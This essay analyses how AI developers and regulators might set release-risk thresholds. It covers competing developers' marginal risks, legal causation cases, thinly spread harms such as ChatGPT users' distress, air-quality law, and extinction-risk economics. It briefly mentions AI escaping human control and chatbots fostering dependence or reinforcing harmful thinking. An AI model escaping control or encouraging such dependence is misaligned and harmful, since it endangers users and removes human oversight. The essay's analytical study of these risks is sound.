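Meta included the comparison in its definition of danger. The first version of its framework, published in 2025, rated a model's risk as Critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that Meta could not prevent by other means. Under a literal reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each say that neither model was unique. The second version mostly avoids this problem because its test is whether a model would contribute substantially to a scenario, which can be true of both models. But the Critical rating still depends partly on what would "otherwise" be impossible. Meta also excludes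 harms that were already possible without general-purpose AI. Using the world without such AI as the baseline is more demanding for a developer than using its competitors' latest models.

### Ten developers release in turn

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and ten developers each release a model that adds one percentage point. A regulator lets each developer add up to two percentage points to the risk that exists when that developer releases its model.

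| Developer | Risk before release | Risk after release | Increase over the latest level | Increase over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2nd | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3rd | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10th | 10% | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten developers pass, although the yearly risk of catastrophe has risen from 1% to 11%. At 11% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is about 69%, compared with about 10% at 1% a year. The regulator updated the baseline after every release, so each developer's baseline included the risk added by earlier developers, and the total rose without anyone lying about the risk or breaking the rule.

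A baseline fixed at the original 1% would stop the third developer. That protects the public, but the third developer can complain that its model is no more dangerous than the first. A rule that gives the whole allowance to whoever releases first would also encourage companies to hurry. A fairer method would give each of the ten developers a limit of 0.2 points, so each would need safeguards that removed 80% of its model's risk. Only a regulator or an agreement among all ten could enforce this, because a single developer cannot make the others follow their limits.

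If criminals need only one of the models, the developers' marginal risks can add up to less than the total risk. Suppose that releasing any one of the ten models would raise the yearly risk by ten points and releasing the rest would add nothing. Each developer that expects the other nine to go ahead can truthfully put its own marginal risk at zero, even though the releases together raise the public's risk by ten points.

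The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides such a total by averaging each developer's contribution over every possible order of release. Each of the ten developers would come first in a tenth of the orders, adding ten points, and would add nothing in the rest, so its share is one point. That is within the two-point limit, so all ten could release. A regulator therefore also needs a limit on the total, however it divides the responsibility.

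### Whether restraint achieves anything

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company that stops may protect nobody and lose its influence over the companies that continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that a leading company can improve the others through a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy its published safety methods, and they become more interested in a practice when job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Amodei believes that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic has also said a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

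The defence that a safer model displaces riskier ones works better for accidents than for crime. If customers move from a careless company's model to a careful one's, fewer models will delete the wrong database or break into somebody else's system. Criminals, however, will choose whichever available model has the weakest safeguards, so a safer competitor does little to stop an attack on a water company.

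Critics reply that each company will cite the last one's recklessness to excuse its own. If every developer blocked 95% of dangerous requests until one lowered its standard to 80%, a second could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the first. A third could then cite both. OpenAI's conditions would stop it from falling to the level of the weakest company, and its promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully might prevent a large drop. A series of small drops would be harder to prevent, since each developer could say that its own made no meaningful difference.

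Competition can also begin before anyone weakens a safeguard. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race by racing to build more capable AI itself, and that its safety standards are too low to make this worthwhile. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less powerfully.

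Anthropic's recent conduct is evidence that restraint by one company can be useful. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports the company's claim that this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security makes a model harder to steal, whatever competitors do. A six-week delay does not show that a company could withstand a year-long one, but Anthropic's case against stopping alone is weaker if short delays are this useful.

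### When someone else would have done the harm

A defendant can usually defeat a negligence claim by showing that the harm would have happened anyway, but courts make an exception for overdetermined harm, where either of two causes would have been enough. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that joined another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property, which either fire alone would have destroyed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other. The court suggested that the result might differ if the other fire had been much larger or had a natural cause.

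The other danger can still affect what the defendant owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed an electric wire and died of the shock. The New Hampshire Supreme Court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company should pay little for the loss of his future life. By that reasoning, if criminals were certain to have attacked a water company with another model, its customers might have a smaller claim against the developer of the model the criminals used.

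A court has also rejected a version of the argument before the harm occurred. The Dutch government said that the Netherlands produced only a tiny part of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In *State of the Netherlands v. Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court replied that each country must do its part, and upheld an order to cut emissions. The judges relied on human rights law, which binds governments more directly than companies, but each of the ten developers could offer the same excuse.

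Philosophers disagree with the excuse for similar reasons. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would kill him. Neither person's shot changes the outcome, but Parfit concludes that both act wrongly because together they kill him. Together they could have spared his life, just as the ten developers could have spared the public a ten-point risk.

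Anthropic's defence is closer to a case from Bernard Williams (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take it. Someone who cares only about total consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves. A defender of cost-benefit balancing can reply that the potential victims care more about who makes the weapons than about George's conscience. The strength of that reply depends on whether George would slow the work down or be just as productive as his rival.

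When a developer owes a duty to customers as a class, it matters whether they could have been safer. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one makes the customers no safer and deprives users of its benefits. The customers then have little to complain about, and the earlier release excuses the developer.

A rival's planned release is a much weaker excuse than one that has already happened. In the table of baselines, the developer would still expose customers to an extra month of danger. The safeguard would cost $25 million for that month and prevent harm worth about $21 million, the same ratio as over a full year, so ALARP would still require it. Once the rival had released its model, the safeguard would save nobody, and the developer could switch it off under ALARP. The rival could then argue that a safeguard on its own model was pointless too. If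 both installed one, they would prevent 19 deaths a year at a total cost of $600 million.

Someone who believes in the duty should therefore ask what the developers could do together, as well as what each could do alone. No customer would agree to a principle that let every company endanger her because the others would do so anyway. A developer that could not protect the customers by itself would still owe them a serious effort to get its rival to install the safeguard, or to get a regulator to require both companies to install it.

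### How quickly rivals catch up

The dispute depends partly on how long competitors take to match a dangerous ability, and somebody could measure that. With the same invented figures, a developer prevents more harm by withholding its model if the rival takes longer to catch up.

| Time until the rival releases an equivalent | Deaths prevented in the first year | Each customer's added risk if the developer releases now |
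|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 3 months | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 12 months | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

The release would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the rival took longer than about five weeks. A developer that wanted to go ahead would therefore have a strong reason to predict a short delay.

The useful figure is the time until criminals can get equivalent help from another model. General comparisons of models are not enough to establish it. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence, but it says so while arguing for policies to keep them behind. A rival model could match the average test score and still be much worse at attacking control software. It could also have the same ability but better safeguards, so that its release would not give criminals the same help.

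How soon a rival releases a comparable model may depend on what the leading developer does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose the rival would need twelve months if the developer withheld its model, but only one month if it could train on the released model's answers. The developer should not use the one-month figure as its baseline, because the rival would catch up that fast only if the developer released the model. If such a model would cause 20 deaths a year once anyone released it, withholding it would prevent 20 deaths in the first year, rather than the 1.7 implied by the one-month figure.

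Researchers could test this by comparing abilities that companies withheld with similar ones that they released, and recording how long rivals took to match each. Anthropic's defence would be stronger if rivals caught up just as fast in both cases, whereas the case for restraint would be stronger if withholding added many months and utilities used that time to repair their software, even if every rival eventually caught up. A company that relies on a competitor's expected release could also publish the date and ability it predicts, so that outsiders can check whether the prediction was right.

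## Harms spread thinly over many people

Ten developers can each add a small risk to the same public. A single release can also harm many people so slightly that none of them has much to complain about, even though the total harm exceeds the total gain to users. A developer that weighs total harm against total benefit would refuse that release, but one that only limits the harm to each person, or to each class of people, would probably go ahead.

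Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model makes convincing fake messages very cheap to produce. Two hundred million people who never use the model each lose $2 worth of time a year working out which messages are real. Ten million users gain $30 each. The users gain $300 million in total and everyone else loses $400 million, so someone weighing costs against benefits would withhold the model to avoid a net loss of $100 million.

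A limit on the risk of death is irrelevant because nobody dies, and a limit on financial loss would have to be below $2 per person to stop the release. Treating the 200 million as a class makes no difference, since its typical member also loses $2. A duty to weigh the harm to the class against the class's own benefit would forbid the release, because these people get nothing from the model. But it would also forbid a release that cost each of them one cent, so it would need an exemption for trivial losses, and $2 a year is trivial. Comparing individuals, as Keating does, even favours the release, because each user loses $30 if the developer withholds the model and nobody else loses more than $2 if the developer releases it.

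A balancer would also look for a better option than withholding the model. If a $150 million filter stopped three-quarters of the fake messages, the harm would fall to $100 million and the release would produce a net gain of $50 million. A developer that considers a $2 harm too small to count has no reason to buy the filter.

Thinly spread harm can also be severe for a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. If a model exposed 200 million people to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000, the British lower limit, about 200 of them would die each year. Someone weighing costs against benefits would value that loss at $2.6 billion. The limit on individual risk would allow these deaths, and so would a limit on societal risk if they came in separate incidents.

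### Whether small complaints add up

Parfit's "harmless torturers" are the best-known philosophical case of thinly spread harm. As the writer Julian Sanchez retells it, a thousand victims are each strapped to an electrical machine. In the first version, each of a thousand torturers flips a switch that causes one victim agony. In the second, each torturer turns a dial that raises the current in all the machines too slightly for any victim to notice. The victims suffer just as much, but each torturer can say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit concludes that the torturers in the second version act no less wrongly, because we should also consider what our actions do in combination with other people's.

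Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit treats pain as the standard example of harm and assumes that we can chain comparisons of pain together. A victim who cannot feel the difference between one setting on a torture device and the next might call each setting no worse than the last, although the first is painless and the thousandth is agony. The objection matters more for a gradual decline in how much people can trust what they read than for losses of money or time, since $2 is a definite amount even if its owner never notices losing it.

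Each victim of Parfit's torturers ends up in agony and so has a serious complaint against the group, whereas nobody in the fake-message example loses more than $2. Someone could therefore condemn the torturers and still deny that 200 million trivial losses amount to a serious wrong. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers a case closer to the fake-message example, in which people would inflict a small but noticeable harm on each of many victims, and asks what others may do to stop them.

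Scanlon's contractualism supports that denial, because it lets people object only on their own behalf. An example from Frances Kamm makes the view attractive. Rescuers can save only one of two people, and if they save the second, they can also cure a bystander's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, calls Scanlon's rule the "Individualist Restriction" and argues against it. Following such a rule repeatedly can make everybody worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes his example of a rule that gives one person another year of life rather than giving any number of other people another minute each. If a million people took turns receiving the year, each would gain one year and miss 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years.

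A series of AI releases can leave everyone worse off even if each release passes a test that compares one person's gain with another's loss. Suppose 210 million people are split evenly among 21 models, so that each model has 10 million users. Each release gives that model's users $30 each and costs everyone else $2 each, so it passes the test. After all 21 releases, each person has gained $30 once and lost $2 twenty times, for a net loss of $10.

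A contractualist can reply by judging the whole series, as Keating does with driving. Everyone could object to a rule that permits all 21 releases, since it costs each of them $10. But this reply works only if people take turns using the models. If the same 10 million people used every model, they would gain $630 each while the others lost $42 each. Comparing individuals' gains and losses would then justify the whole series, despite a net loss of $2.1 billion. Some contractualists remain unpersuaded by arguments from totals. In *One by one*, Steuwer argues that respecting people as separate means considering each person's point of view separately, and defends an approach that retains scepticism about adding complaints together.

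Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). We may add up smaller complaints only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side. To test for relevance, he asks whether a person may put her own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. You may keep $2 even if giving it up would bring a stranger $30, so the small losses count and the developer should withhold the model. But you must give up $2 to save a stranger's life, so no number of television viewers could outweigh the trapped technician.

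Voorhoeve's rule and balancing give different answers when the benefit is saving lives. Suppose the model's $300 million benefit consisted of 23 lives saved. A balancer would still withhold the model, because the other people would together lose about $17.4 million for each life saved. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the developer would ignore the $2 losses and release the model. Many people would probably agree with him here, but his rule can produce inconsistent rankings. Enough headaches might outweigh a broken arm, enough broken arms might outweigh a case of paralysis, and enough cases of paralysis might outweigh a death, yet no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

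### What legal and company thresholds leave out

Most existing thresholds also fail to cover thinly spread harms. California and New York, for example, define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model to defraud ten million people of $200 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, twice the states' threshold for property damage, but each fraud would fall far below that threshold. Meta's framework is an exception because it counts large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome.

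Some harms occur without a specific incident. A user may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or readers may slowly lose the ability to tell reliable articles from invented ones. If companies hire fewer junior staff because models can do their work, a rejected applicant cannot identify which release led to her rejection, and the wages she would have earned probably do not count as property damage. Someone weighing costs against benefits would count her loss, but also the savings to employers and customers, which might be larger. Someone with a duty to consider disproportionate harm would consider young applicants separately.

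The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that company frameworks tend to concentrate on some risks and place less emphasis on others, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard (2026) tries to explain this pattern by comparing documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to stay in frameworks that companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A harm of $2 per person is too small to pass the severity filter, and a loss of trust in information is very hard to measure.

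Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. The company removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms, and said it would handle persuasion through usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard objects that this left no published threshold, no response promised in advance and no public record of how the company's thinking changed. In May 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation, which largely overlaps with persuasion, in the separate document it wrote to meet new laws. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the change to regulators in California and the EU.

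The dates support that explanation, but published documents show which risks a company kept more clearly than they show why. OpenAI also had a defensible reason to remove persuasion, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. But Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in 2025.

Companies can also leave out catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for justifying its exclusions. The framework covered disinformation and unlawful discrimination but omitted loss of control and automated AI research without explanation.

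### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a thinly spread risk. The company estimated what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency or of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The table converts these percentages to numbers of people using the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The actual number of weekly users was somewhat higher.

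| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would double-count users who show more than one sign. The figures also cover a single week. Over a year, the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

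OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations involves false positives, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. As a hypothetical example of how large the error could be, if 800,000 users really showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that found 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people. About 480,000 of them would be flagged by mistake.

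Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People contemplate suicide without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already in trouble. If ChatGPT's replies caused one in every thousand of the 1.2 million to attempt suicide, that would be 1,200 people. If its replies also kept two in every thousand from an attempt, it would have prevented 1,200 more attempts than it caused. The percentage in the table would be the same in either case. People who weigh harms against benefits therefore need evidence of causation as much as people who set a harm threshold.

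We have some reason to suspect that chatbots contribute to harm. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that experts warn chatbots can encourage emotional dependence and reinforce harmful thinking, especially in people with a history of mental illness. These are possible mechanisms and do not show how often people are harmed.

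The month after OpenAI published its estimates, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). The lawsuits address causation directly, but only as allegations. A court that examined all of a person's conversations might decide whether a chatbot contributed to that person's death, but its verdict would not show how many other users were affected. A randomised trial would be better evidence. A developer that improved its safeguards could first give them to randomly chosen users, then compare how many people with and without them needed emergency care.

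OpenAI instead measured the model's replies, and estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced those that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed the guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. Better replies probably help, but the tests did not measure what happened to people afterwards.

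OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. It can therefore consider these harms before a release, even though its Preparedness Framework does not cover them. It has not said what test score, or what number of people harmed, would make it withhold a model.

The people in the table are users, so in principle they agreed to use the product. That agreement means little for someone in a psychotic episode, and that person's family never agreed.

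### Four possible repairs

A regulator could cap each person's total loss from all releases. In the series of 21 models, a cap of $20 a year would stop the eleventh release. The first ten would already have caused a net loss of $1 billion, so a cumulative cap limits the damage without preventing it. It works better in cases like Parfit's torturers, where small contributions from many releases add up to serious harm to each victim.

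A regulator could also limit total harm. A ceiling of $350 million would stop the fake-message model, which does $400 million of harm, but it would also stop an equally harmful model that brought its users $10 billion. A regulator who raised the ceiling in line with the benefits would be weighing costs against benefits. The total is more useful for deciding when to require a cost-benefit analysis. A developer that expected its model to do more than, say, $100 million of harm in small amounts could have to publish one for a regulator to check. Fixed limits would still protect people from severe harm.

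Defining the class by vulnerability helps when the harm falls severely on a few people. Suppose a chatbot caused 80 deaths a year among 800 million users. The average risk would be 1 in 10 million, about the same as from lightning. If all the deaths occurred among 400,000 users with a particular illness, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the British upper limit. But the developer may not know who has the illness, and finding out could require intrusive checks on everyone. Defining the class this way also does not help with the fake messages, which harm everyone equally.

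Finally, a developer could monitor a model after release and have a duty to withdraw it if the harm passed a stated level. OpenAI's estimates show that a company can look for signs of distress this way, at least with a hosted model. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies can miss an increase in deaths of less than about 10%, so the duty might never apply even if the model was killing people. Withdrawal can also hurt users who have become attached to the model, and it will not undo harms such as a career that never started. A developer that relied on this approach would need to say in advance which measurements would lead it to act, and would probably have to restrict the model gradually.

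### A precedent in air-quality law

US law already limits one kind of thinly spread harm. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in the air people breathe. These limits apply whatever the source, so they cover the combined effect of thousands of chimneys that individually make no noticeable difference. The EPA sets the limits to protect sensitive groups, such as people with asthma, as well as the average person.

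In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), businesses and several states argued that the EPA should consider cost when it sets pollution limits. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the law forbids this. The EPA must find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, reduce it to leave "an adequate margin of safety", and set the limit there. The challengers pointed out that an expensive rule can damage health by closing industries and impoverishing their workers. The Court accepted this, but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the law, by letting each state consider cost when it decides which sources must reduce their pollution.

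A regulator could take a similar approach to AI by setting a limit on total harm from all models, then using costs to decide which developers should do the most to meet it. That would help with the ten developers whose individual risks look small, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to accept the fake messages when their total harm is high and the benefits are greater, because a limit set without regard to cost doesn't weigh harms against benefits.

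The law is also hard to apply to pollutants with no safe level. Soot and ozone do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the EPA cannot set a limit from the science alone. Justice Breyer wrote separately in *Whitman* that the law does not require the EPA to eliminate every risk. He thought the agency could consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and which risks the public ordinarily tolerates.

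Two heads of the EPA chose different limits for fine soot within four years. In 2020, one kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, giving weight to the average concentration across a group of studies, which was 13.5. In 2024, his successor lowered the limit to 9, just below the lowest long-term average in the key US studies, which was 9.3. New research and a unanimous scientific committee supported a stricter limit, but he also interpreted some of the older evidence differently. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision while acknowledging that it was not the only permissible one.

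The EPA had estimated that the lower limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths and more than 800,000 cases of asthma symptoms, according to AP (2026). Under President Trump, the agency asked the court to strike down its own rule, partly because his predecessor's officials had ignored costs. A spokeswoman said the rule would cost Americans "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars". Preventing 4,500 deaths is worth $58.5 billion at $13 million each, so if the estimates of deaths and costs are roughly right, someone weighing costs against benefits would probably have kept the rule too.

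The court refused the agency's request. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* presents the decision as an example of judges stopping a government from changing a rule without following the proper procedure. By contrast, OpenAI could drop persuasion from its framework just by publishing a new version. The soot limit may still be overturned, because the Kentucky Attorney General has petitioned the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

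Air-quality limits are an exception even in US law, because regulators must set them without considering costs. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, notes that *Whitman* left agencies free to consider costs unless Congress expressly forbids it. The limits also take effect slowly. The deadline for designating areas that breach the 2024 soot limit is in 2027, according to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

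Harms from AI are harder to measure. Regulators can measure soot in micrograms, but they have no comparable unit for unreliable information or emotional dependence. A regulator that wanted to copy the air-quality method could start with fraud, because victims lose a definite amount of money. It would still have to estimate how much criminals would have stolen without AI.

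## Harms that could be catastrophic

Some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could kill most or all of humanity, either because somebody uses it to start a pandemic or because it escapes human control. Fake messages can also reach everybody, but they do very little harm to each person. Every rule for deciding whether to release a model gives strange results when the whole world is at risk.

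### One chance in 10,000 of killing everyone

The water company's customers can complain that they face a danger other people don't. If releasing a model exposes all 8 billion people to the same chance of death, no class faces more risk than another, so a duty based on differences in risk between classes does not apply.

Other versions of the duty still apply. People who face the same danger may benefit by very different amounts, so a farmer who never uses the model can object that she bears the risk and gets nothing in return. A guaranteed minimum level of safety would also protect her, since it doesn't depend on how much risk anyone else faces.

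An individual risk limit applies but is surprisingly lenient. If a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people within a year, each person's risk only just meets the British upper limit. The expected number of deaths is 800,000. At $13 million per death, that is a loss of about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. The same limit forbids the water company release if it lacks its safeguard, although the expected number of deaths in that case is 20.

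ALARP would partly offset this leniency. A safeguard that halved the risk of extinction would prevent an expected loss of about $5 trillion, so the developer would have to install it at almost any price. If no such safeguard existed, ALARP would add no further requirement.

A societal-risk limit does distinguish between the two releases, because it allows a lower probability for a larger number of deaths. If a regulator extended the British limit for transporting dangerous substances to 8 billion deaths, it would allow a yearly probability of 1 in 80 billion. The release that could kill that many people would exceed this limit by a factor of 8 million. But an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in 100 million years, so the natural risk exceeds the limit too, and no test could show that a model meets it. A regulator would do better to choose a limit specifically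 for extinction than to extend the one for dangerous freight.

Any limit has to cover more than one release. If developers made 50 releases like this one, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one killed everybody would be about 1 in 200. With one release a year, nobody's yearly risk would exceed 1 in 10,000. To keep the total risk from all 50 at 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to limit each release to about 1 in 500,000.

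### Expected losses without a limit

Cost-benefit balancing is much stricter than the individual limit in this example. For a release worth $1 billion, it would rule out any chance of extinction above about 1 in 100 million. But that calculation requires a known probability and a maximum loss.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) sets out a "dismal theorem" about distributions with fat tails, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose a disaster ten times as deadly is always a tenth as likely. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths adds one expected death, a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths adds another, and so on, so the total depends on the largest disaster the analyst includes.

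The theorem shows how a fat tail can appear even when an analyst starts with a thin one:

1. The analyst assumes that the growth of future consumption follows a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very unlikely.
2. She does not know how wide the curve is and has to estimate its width from limited data.
3. Allowing for the possibility that the true curve is wider gives her a slightly different distribution, called Student's t, which has fat tails.
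4. As outcomes get worse and people get poorer, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future has no limit.

Taken literally, this means we should give up almost everything today to protect the future. More data would not remove the problem, because any finite number of observations leaves a fat tail.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he ties to how much a society values its own survival. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the analysis has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, up to 99.9%. Nobody knows the right number. Dismissing the worst outcomes as "too speculative" does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on which outcomes the analyst dismisses. He argues that the only legitimate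 way to avoid the problem is to have strong reasons to think that the total damage is limited.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem depends on two strong assumptions. One is that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Under this assumption, we should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 100 billion billion. Real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinous. Pindyck also argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that the extreme conclusion disappears once the value of an extra dollar has an upper bound.

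The other assumption is that the tail is very fat. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite only if

η < k + 1

Here η is the exponent used earlier for distributional weights, which economists also call risk aversion, and k is smaller when the tail is fatter. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found values of about 4.2 for economic disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. Even if k were 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which is higher than economists normally observe. *Testing the dismal theorem* found that two of three common climate models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to the future.

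The reply about the asteroid applies equally to AI, but the evidence from past recessions and wars does not, because none of them involved an AI system that could threaten everyone. Nordhaus himself lists "robotic enslavement" among the remote possibilities that deserve attention.

He also suggests checking whether a decision changes as less likely disasters are included. For example, an engineer who plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. She can repeat the calculation for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the safe distance levels off, she can stop, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance. A developer could run the same check on a release decision. It should count only outcomes that the release makes more or less likely, since disasters that would happen anyway do not affect the choice.

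### Faster growth against extinction

The benefits of AI might also be enormous. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. He chose these numbers for illustration.

Society should keep using the AI until

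value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10. People should therefore keep using the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

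How long people should use the AI depends on their risk aversion, η. If η is 1, they should use it for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% chance. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

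Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (η) | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

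When η is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how well off money can make anyone, so even infinite consumption is not worth much risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify more risk because they give people extra years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. If AI halved the ordinary death rate, even quite cautious people should accept a risk of extinction of more than one in four.

Cost-benefit balancing allows far more risk here than an individual risk limit does. The lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is 190 times the British limit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent.

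Neither result justifies a particular release, because these models treat AI as one decision for all of humanity. A single product adds only a little to growth, and a safer product might bring the same growth a year later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait if safety work can reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in his code, found that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he notes, many people would disagree, and their view would lead to lower limits.

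### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) goes further than Jones and compares creating AI far more capable than humans to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. Unlike in Russian roulette, to which critics often compare AI, refusing to take the risk does not keep people safe, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

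His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average. If superintelligent AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more. Launching it would therefore increase their average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the AI safer. The best time to launch depends on how quickly the risk falls compared with how many people die in the meantime. By his formula, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19% if safety work reduces it by 10% each year, or to about 3% if safety work halves it each year. Preferring earlier benefits, or assuming that people value extra years less as their lives get longer, can change these results, but long delays remain unusual.

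Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system, then pause for months or perhaps a few years, when they can test it instead of guessing what it will be like. A company ahead of its competitors could use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

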